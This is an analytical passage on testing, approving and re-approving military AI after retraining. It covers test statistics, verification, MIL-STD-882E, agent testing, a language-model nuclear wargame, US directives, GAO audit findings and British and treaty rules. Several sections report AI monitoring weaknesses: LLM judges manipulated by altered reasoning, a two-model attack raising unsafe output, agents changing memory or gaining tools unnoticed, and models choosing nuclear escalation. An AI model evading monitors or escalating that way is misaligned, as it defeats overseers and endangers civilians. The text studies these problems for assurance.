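Suppose a target detector has passed 3,000 trials, and its developers then retrain it to recognise vehicles under netting. The rule of three assumes the same failure rate across all trials, but the retrained version may have a higher or lower rate. Until the developers test that version, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100%.

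Developers can't keep counting earlier test flights just by showing that the parameters changed very little. The drone detector that lost nearly everything it had learned in its third round of training had parameters that changed less in that round than in the one before. Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, is a good way to find lost skills. It takes almost no time with stored pictures, but repeating 3,000 flights takes as long as it did the first time. Stored pictures also stop being a useful test if developers keep adjusting each version until it passes, because the developers are then in effect training the system on the test.

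The developers can apply some of the old evidence to the new version only if they have a separate reason to believe that it fails no more often than the old one. Zhao and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference that can use such a belief. An assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The calculation then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. The method can compare two versions of a vehicle, or the same vehicle in two places.

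*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies it to a driverless car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. For each season, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. For that, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 in summer, and further winter driving helped less and less.

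The car's software in this example did not change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work. The 90% figure would be much harder to justify for a retrained target detector, because although weather records can show that summer has less rain, no similar record can show that retraining did not make the detector worse at something it could already do.

The case for relying on earlier test results after a software change is strongest when the change cannot affect the part that was tested. If someone replaces the planner, earlier trials of a separate geofence monitor still count, but trials of how well the old planner chose targets do not.

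Operators can also collect new evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which operators start with a limited deployment and expand it as safe operation improves a cautious forecast of the system's safety. This seems reasonable for a surveillance drone over empty sea, but it is much harder to defend for a weapon near a town, where early failures could kill people who had no say in the deployment.

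### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. A tiny invented network shows how. Its input x is the brightness of an object, and its two neurons calculate

a = max(0, 1 − x) and b = max(0, 2x − 1)

The network labels the object a lorry if a − b is positive. Suppose the brightness x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Then a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is between 0 and 0.2. The difference is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the network labels the object a lorry at every brightness in the range.

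In a larger network, this simple method soon gives bounds too wide to prove anything, because it combines worst cases that cannot happen together. Verification programs then split the problem by which neurons are on (above zero) and which are off. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, a 91-digit number. Good programs can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but the work can still grow very quickly as the network grows.

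The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental set of 45 networks that advise a drone how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as distance and speed. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved several properties of these networks, including that most of them never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

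Newer verification programs can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only a narrow property, typically that the label of one particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Such a proof does not cover changes caused by snow, netting or a different viewing angle. Engineers also cannot prove that a model never labels an ambulance as a launcher, because nobody has a formula that describes every possible picture of an ambulance.

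A proof applies only to the parameters that the program checked, so retraining invalidates it too. But a computer can attempt the proof again without another test flight, which makes verification attractive for small networks that change often.

### Monitoring in service

Once a system is in use, its operators can compare its behaviour with the test results. They might record how many objects it flags per hour, how its confidence scores are distributed and how often people reject its alerts. If people rejected 8% of alerts in trials and now reject 20%, somebody has to investigate whether the cause is a new type of camouflage, a dirty lens, a bad update or something else. These records may also show no clear sign of a problem before a wrong strike happens.

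A falling rejection rate is just as ambiguous because, as Richard and colleagues note, approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They also warn that if a monitor keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, slow deterioration can become part of that baseline. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed reference from the original tests.

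The Pentagon's guidance gives programme offices little help deciding when a change is serious enough to act on. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the department's main process for buying software. It found weak or missing instructions on what should trigger retraining, how to trace a model's origins and how to manage falling performance. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but offices have to work out for themselves how to apply those documents.

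### Severity and control: MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, normally rates a hazard by its severity and probability. The label "improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million, which would take three million failure-free trials to support. According to the standard's 2012 text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends that text.

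For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. There are five categories of control:

1. Autonomous software controls the hardware, and nobody can count on detecting a fault and stepping in before it does harm.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls the hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in.
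3. Redundant fault-tolerant software gives commands that someone or something else must complete, and independent backups cover each hazard.
4. Influential software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
5. Software with no safety impact does neither.

Severity ranges from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death. Severity and control together determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most checking.

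| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

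For example, a drone might fly without a radio link, find a vehicle, label it and release a weapon. A mistake could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody can step in, so the release function is in control category 1, and its index is 1. If the team leaves any of the required work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

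If the designers add a radio link and a reliable way to abort in time, the function moves to category 2, but its index is still 1. The index becomes 2 only if an operator has to complete the release command and independent backups cover each hazard. Software that only recommends targets might count as influential, which would give it an index of 3. A programme can therefore reduce its workload by arguing that a person is in control. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets suggest that an assessor should ask for evidence of what that person actually checks.

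The method suits learned software poorly because analysing the code can reveal almost nothing about errors caused by the parameters. The code that runs a neural network is mostly short, general-purpose arithmetic, and it can be flawless while the parameters make the network mistake lorries for launchers. The index also measures how much work is required, so completing all of that work does not produce a failure rate.

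### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence. It consists of a claim about a system in a stated use, the evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

Suppose the claim is that a drone will never release a weapon outside its assigned area. The evidence is a proof that its monitor blocks release outside that area, together with 300 flights in which its measured position was never off by more than 20 metres. The argument is that the monitor works if the measured position is accurate enough, and the flights show that it is. A reviewer can ask whether anyone jammed the satellite signal during those flights. If nobody did, the case supports the claim only for places without jamming.

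The format makes such gaps easier to find, but the people who write the case usually want the system approved and may not look very hard for reasons to doubt it.

Engineers also have to update an assurance case when the system changes. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each item of evidence with a version number and a list of the inputs behind it. If engineers replace a component, software can then identify the old component's reliability test, the failure analysis that used the test result and any later analysis that relied on both. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises teams to work out what evidence a change will need before making the change, and notes that learned components are likely to need different evidence from other parts.

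Both methods start when somebody declares a change, so they would miss the notes that an agent saves in its memory.

### Why agents are harder to test

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, on testing AI and autonomous systems, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

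| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can divide the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | An agent puts together new actions as it works |
| Specification | They know what inputs it will receive | An agent chooses which sources to search |
| Specification | Its connections to other systems are fixed | An agent can gain tools and sub-agents after approval |
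| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, and memory can link one trial to another |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | An agent can reorder its priorities |
| Composition | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents act on one another's free-form text |
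| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | An agent's behaviour is opaque and changeable, and its work is fast |

One of their examples shows how sampling can fail. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and examine only the harmless one.

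The loss of stability also undermines the test statistics. A planning agent may produce different plans from the same request, so testers have to run it many times and measure how much the plans vary. If the agent remembers earlier runs, the trials are not independent and the rule of three does not apply. Testers can restore the same memory before each run, but the result then applies only to the agent with that memory, and the agent in the headquarters may have a different memory a month later.

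Testing the parts separately can miss a fault in the combination. A supply plan, a strike plan and a reconnaissance plan may each be sound but assume different timetables. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that testers cannot infer a system's safety from the safety of its parts, though it did not involve a command system.

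They conclude that the published methods cannot support a claim as broad as "this agent is safe to use in a headquarters". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as the methods mature.

| Narrow claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can be trusted in one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a written description of that setting | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
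| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks good | Checks on every recorded step | Correct behaviour is often ambiguous |
| Dangerous actions must pass a rule check before they happen | Proofs and tests of the rules | A commander's intent is vaguer than a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A stable average can hide unstable parts |
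| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and runs with altered memories | Few systems record where a memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information | Tests that trace and repair dependent records | Harm may come before the correction |
| Testers can measure and explain how the whole differs from its parts | The same scenarios with agents arranged differently | There are too many arrangements to test |
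| Testers can observe and describe what passes between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Agents often communicate in ordinary prose |
| Testers can trace a failure and see how it spreads | Known faults planted between agents | A false statement can look valid |
| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the group | Monitoring in tests and in use | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

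The rule check seems the most useful of these for now, because testers can examine the code that blocks an agent's requests without understanding the agent. Examining that code would not show that the agent's plans are good.

Checking each step is harder because the record can run to thousands of lines. Testers can use another language model to judge the steps, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such judges can be manipulated. Changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised a judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying an agent.

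One proposal for agents whose memory grows is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved. Operators could periodically give both versions the same sample of live inputs and compare the results. Differences would show how much the agent's behavior had changed, but not which version was right.

None of the ten claims covers whether an officer can really supervise an agent. Until testers agree on how to measure this, the promise of human oversight rests mainly on an operator being present.

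The review acknowledges important limits. It used public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers may use methods that nobody has written down. It includes no experiments, and many of the proposed remedies are untested in military command. The review makes a good case that the usual argument from test to use has gaps, but it cannot show how large they are for a particular agent. An agent with no lasting memory and three fixed tools would probably fit most of the old assumptions fairly well.

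### Language models in wargames

Wargames can test how a model behaves over a long series of decisions against an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the player whose action it had replaced.

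At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident raised GPT-5.2's chosen level of escalation to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
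|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The most useful result for testers is probably that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games might have called the model cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot completely separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Even so, the result is a good reason to vary the deadline when testing a planning agent.

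The 95% figure does not predict how often a fielded system would recommend a nuclear strike. It comes from only 21 games, which were not a random sample of real crises. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models played fictional leaders, one of them known for being unpredictable, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might not come again. An agent that prepares options for an officer has different instructions, and it has tools and permissions that these models lacked.

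The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have escalated less in the same games. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This comparison makes the concern more credible, but it used different models and a different game.

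A more relevant test for a headquarters would use the actual agent with its normal instructions, tools and memory. Testers could give it the same planning task many times, with and without a deadline, and have experienced officers do the task under the same conditions.

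## Who approves a system, and must it be approved again when it changes?

Before a weapon enters service, somebody has to decide that its test results are good enough. For most American autonomous weapons, three senior Pentagon officials decide whether to approve the system, once before development and again before use. They must decide again if a later version differs "substantially" from the one they approved, but the published rules do not state whether retraining a model counts as a substantial difference.

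### The two approvals under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy that also defines autonomous weapons, sets out who approves a weapon that requires senior review, first before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the decision on development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the decision on fielding.

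Before development, the officials mostly check a design and a set of plans. Among other things, they must verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- the weapon will keep to the time and area that the commander intended
- its targeting logic and the way crews will use it take account of the risk to anyone and anything that is not a target
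- the developers have a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who interferes
- lawyers have done a preliminary review.

Before the weapon enters service, the officials need test results that measure its reliability in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Crews must have suitable training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Somebody must be ready to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data and the way crews use it. Lawyers must also have finished their review.

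The directive calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to further research, so the officials could accept 300 failure-free trials for one weapon and demand 3,000 for another.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks; similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels; and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

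The fourth exemption probably covers many jammers, since the 2012 edition of the directive gave some forms of electronic attack as the example for that exemption. Jammers are also the weapons best suited to learning during a mission. The three officials may therefore never review the type of weapon most likely to change itself in the field, although the directive's testing rules still apply to it.

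The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms or mines. It also excludes software that is not a weapon system, a gap that CSIS wants to close.

A military service initially decides whether its weapon needs the review, and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. If a programme claims an exemption, it should document its reasons before development and again before fielding. The service therefore has an interest in what it decides, but others can check its documented reasons.

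In an urgent case, any of the senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so the services must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

### What happens after a change

The directive has two rules for changes, and the one on testing reaches much further than the one on approval.

A modified weapon needs new approval from the senior officials only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those originally approved. The difference must also be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. For example, a drone approved to attack radars would clearly need new approval before it could attack lorries.

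Under the testing rule, "any further changes to the system" after the first round of operational tests "will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification, validation, testing and evaluation). The Pentagon's director of operational testing directs this work, which is meant to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

The directive's text does not mention machine learning, although some summaries say that it requires a retest after changes caused by machine learning. Its phrase "any further changes" is broad enough to include a retrained model. It is much less clear how the rule could work for a model that learns during a mission. The rule is written for engineers who can test a new version before anyone relies on it, whereas a weapon that updates itself over enemy territory would already be using the change.

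The details of the rule also fit older software better. Testers must look for new "operating states", and each new or revised state needs extra testing. A drone might have four states: search, track, attack and return. If engineers add a fifth, in which the drone waits on a rooftop for a vehicle to pass, testers can see it in the design and examine it. If the engineers instead retrain the perception model, the drone keeps the same four states and the same rules for moving between them, but it may enter the attack state for vehicles it would have ignored before.

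For some learning systems, officials could approve the learning rule and its limits once, and let that approval cover every later adjustment. This would suit a flight controller whose gain must stay within fixed limits, but not a target detector, because nobody can check its possible versions in advance. The directive neither provides for such an approval nor forbids it.

Commanders in the field also must not modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without specific approval. A unit that unlocked a drone's software without approval to let the drone choose its own targets would break this rule, even if the unit didn't change the model.

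### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. No new text seems to have appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the best public guide to the rules.

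The update may loosen them. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had earlier ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that it would reassess its previous restraints. The Senate panel has approved its own rules, but its approval does not make them law.

NSPM-11 requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor "the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition is useful for software that plans fuel deliveries, since an officer who sees a bad plan can fix it. It is weak for a weapon because it doesn't require a person to be able to stop an attack in time. An army that discovers a wrong strike and corrects the software the next day could claim to have met the definition.

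The definition implies that a system that rewrites its own memory without keeping a record would be hard to call controllable, because people cannot correct a change they do not know about. The memorandum does not state this explicitly.

The definition of robustness is more demanding because a robust system must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. Few perception models can meet that standard. For example, a detector trained on data without snow tends to perform worse when it snows.

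The memorandum also aims to prevent a repeat of the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is not entirely clear whether the exception for government approval applies to all of these actions or only to modification. Either way, the rule covers what a supplier is able to do, so a promise never to use an off switch would not satisfy it.

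Much of this is sensible even to someone who thinks suppliers should be able to set limits. If a supplier must tell the customer and wait for approval before replacing a model, testers have a chance to repeat their work. But the prohibition covers only changes made by companies and adversaries. An agent that stores a misleading note or saves a new tool is neither, so the memorandum covers changes made by a supplier more clearly than changes the system makes to itself.

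Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and checking it while it is in use. These methods could specify when a retrained model needs a retest. They might not become public, since the memorandum allows classified versions.

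### The counter-drone memorandum

A more recent order shows how the Pentagon handles urgent changes. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons against small drones, which have been appearing over American bases. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. A joint task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

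The US military services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The release does not define a material change or mention retrained models.

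*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new version dated 5 November. The reported corrections change which lawyers handle the work and where completed legal reviews go, but not the rule on repeat reviews.

There is a good case for the rule, because a slow review can lead to deaths, as a careless one can. If the Army has shown that a jammer does not set off munitions stored nearby, the Navy gains little by spending months on the same question while drones fly over its bases.

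Whether a retrained model counts as a material change is less clear. Suppose a gun that defends an airfield gets a new perception model that recognises a fixed-wing drone the old one missed. The gun, ammunition and location stay the same. One official could argue that a new model version is a new configuration, so the ban on repeat reviews does not apply. Another could call it a routine update to the same configuration and insist on evidence of a new risk before allowing a review.

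The second official's position is somewhat circular. Engineers usually discover what a retrained model has forgotten by testing it. If they are allowed to test it closely only after someone identifies a new risk, they may never find out. The gun's software might now misclassify a light aircraft as the fixed-wing drone, but the list of changes would include only "added one drone type".

Small changes can also add up. Suppose developers release 20 updates in a year and each raises the rate of false alerts by 5%. Any single update might not seem material, but the final rate is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times the original. Reviewers would catch this only if they compared each version with the last one they had reviewed, not just with the one before it.

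A reasonable rule would require a quick automated retest of every retrained model, and a full review if the model does noticeably worse on any important type of object. The airfield gun, for example, would have to pass a test on stored recordings of light aircraft and birds, which might take an hour. This would fit the memorandum's aim, because a harmless update would not have to wait for a committee.

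These lower-level reviews matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most other weapons. Many counter-drone weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision, which exempts them from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, so most of the reviews they do get are the ones the memorandum speeds up.

The process also gives officials more incentive to approve a request than to refuse it. An official who refuses must send the task force written reasons, and one who does not act within 30 days can expect the requester to notify Hegseth's office. The release does not describe a similar duty to explain an approval. Officials may give a temporary or conditional approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. This could be a good way to handle a new model version if somebody follows up on the conditions.

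### What auditors found in ten projects

Rules about changes to a system depend on someone noticing the changes. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how well the Pentagon follows its own policy on responsible AI. According to the review, the policy rests on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum and 64 tasks to put them into practice. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

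The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will somebody continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

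The four projects that reported no risks may deserve as much concern as the six with known risks. Any system used in war has risks, and a team that has found some has at least looked for them. The four projects may be simple and harmless, or their teams may not have looked very hard.

The answers on monitoring are more troubling for software that changes. Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to show when a weapon needs more testing. Unless someone watches a system's outputs, nobody will notice that its alerts have doubled since an update, or that an agent has stopped proposing a certain route. But some of the ten projects are not weapons, so the directive may not apply to them.

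The survey also covers only ten cases, and the auditors warned that these cannot show how common the problems are across the department. The answers are fairly old, collected between June and August 2025. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not yet know who will monitor the finished product. Every office had taken at least one step to set up oversight of its project.

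The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI was allowed ten staff but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

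Three people cannot check 378 projects in any depth. If each worked 220 days a year and did nothing else, they would have less than two days per project. The policy leaves most of the work to the services, so the division does not need to examine every project itself, but it has little capacity to notice when a service does the work badly.

The auditors recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum and do not have the force of a department instruction. In January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

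### Britain's JSP 936 and the legal review of weapons

Britain's approach is based on the risk of the AI, whereas the American directive's is based on who selects the target. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024) sets rules for AI throughout the ministry, including software that is not part of a weapon. Teams must assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure this, and these officers report on their progress in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

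The British policy, JSP 936, has the advantage of covering decision-support systems. The American senior review does not cover a program that ranks targets for an officer, because the program is not an autonomous weapon. JSP 936 also imposes a duty that lasts for the system's whole life, which suits software that changes every month better than two approvals at fixed points. But it is an internal policy, and much depends on how thoroughly teams apply it. After retraining a system, a team could change the date on its risk assessment without reassessing the risks.

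Both countries also have lawyers examine new weapons. Britain must do this under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article also binds Russia and China. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

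The lawyers ask, for example, whether a crew can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes needless suffering. The answers for a rifle hardly change after the review, but those for a weapon that finds its own targets depend on how well its model recognises those targets, so the lawyers need the engineers' test results. If the model labels 1% of civilian lorries as launchers before retraining and 10% afterwards, the legal answer might change even though the drone looks the same. No treaty states the error rate at which a weapon becomes unlawful.

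Article 36 does not mention modified weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, advised states in a 2006 guide to review them too. Most lawyers would probably agree that a new target detector deserves another review, but few would want to repeat the full process for every correction to a map.

| Rule | Who decides | What triggers another look | Does retraining count? |
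|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Three senior officials, if the service submits the weapon | A substantial difference, beyond the approved scope | Only if somebody judges it substantial |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | The services and the director of operational testing | Any change after the first operational tests | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Counter-drone memorandum | The services' safety reviewers | A material change that creates a new risk | Unclear |
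| Article 36, with the 2006 guide | Each state's own lawyers | A new or modified weapon | Probably, if it affects targeting |

A serious weakness of legal reviews as an international safeguard is that each state judges its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. If Russia has reviewed its V2U drone, which selects its own targets, outsiders cannot tell what its lawyers concluded or which version they examined.

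Lawyers may also have too little time for a review. Under the counter-drone memorandum, they are expected to finish most reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That is plausible for a jammer that another service has already reviewed, but it is little time to understand a new perception model unless that information includes good test results for the version that crews will use.

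### Should weapons learn after deployment?

The ICRC has argued since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those designed or used to attack people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. Its case against unpredictable weapons starts from the commander's legal duty to judge, before an attack, whether the weapon will hit a military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose tests showed that a weapon misidentifies 2% of vehicles, and it has since been learning for three days. The rate may now be 1% or 10%, but the commander is relying on tests done before the weapon changed.

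One reply is that no commander can predict exactly what will happen, since shells scatter and frightened soldiers misjudge what they see. Commanders need a reliable limit on how bad the result could be, and a learning weapon can have one. A drone that adapts its flight to a damaged wing, within boundaries enforced by a separate monitor, may be predictable in the ways that matter to civilians. The ICRC's wording allows for this because it concerns the weapon's effects, but it does not specify how much prediction is "sufficient". The argument against learning weapons is strong for those that learn whom to attack, but much weaker for those that learn how to fly.

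In 2018, China proposed that states discuss a narrower class of weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances, and evolve. China defined evolution as a weapon learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expect. In a 2022 paper, China still listed self-evolution among the characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon.

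This approach is attractive because major powers might accept it. They would lose little by banning weapons that nobody wants to defend, and a weapon whose behavior develops beyond what its designers expected is an obvious candidate. The approach also treats learning as a problem in its own right, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

But China's proposed ban would cover almost nothing if a weapon must have all five characteristics. The versions of the V2U without a modem choose their own targets and cannot be recalled, but their developers seem to train them on the ground, so they do not evolve in China's sense. A manufacturer could also escape the ban by adding an off switch. The phrase "beyond what people expect" is hard to apply, since a developer could say afterwards that the change was expected. China's 2018 proposal would also have banned only the use of the weapons, so states could still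 have developed them.

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against weapons that can change their own operating rules, particularly the rules for engaging targets, beyond a set framework. An engineer can compare a weapon's permissions with that framework before anyone uses the weapon, regardless of whether it has an off switch or what its designers expected. But retraining a drone's model can change which vehicles the drone attacks without changing any written rule, so the framework would also have to cover the model's parameters.

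Many states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, although not every state that voted for it supports a treaty. The UN secretary-general had called for one by 2026. Supporters argue that national reviews are inadequate because each government reviews its own systems in secret and can rewrite its policy at any time, as the United States is now doing. They can also point to blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before any army used them widely.

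Opponents reply that inspectors could count missiles but could not verify a ban on learning. Two drones may be identical except for one software setting that lets the model update itself, and a crew could change that setting after the inspectors leave. The countries with the most advanced weapons might also refuse to join a ban, and those that do join may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia.

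For these reasons, a treaty would probably be imperfect, but it could still be useful. A ban would influence what companies develop and what allies agree to buy, and it would give investigators a rule to apply after an accident. A requirement to keep logs of every model version could help with verification, but only if governments allow access to them.

More than 50 countries have endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it explicitly mentions self-learning and continuously updating systems. It calls on states to ensure, for example by monitoring, that such systems have not lost critical safety features. The declaration therefore allows for some military systems to learn in use, but it relies on states to detect failures, which they may do only after a safety feature has been lost.

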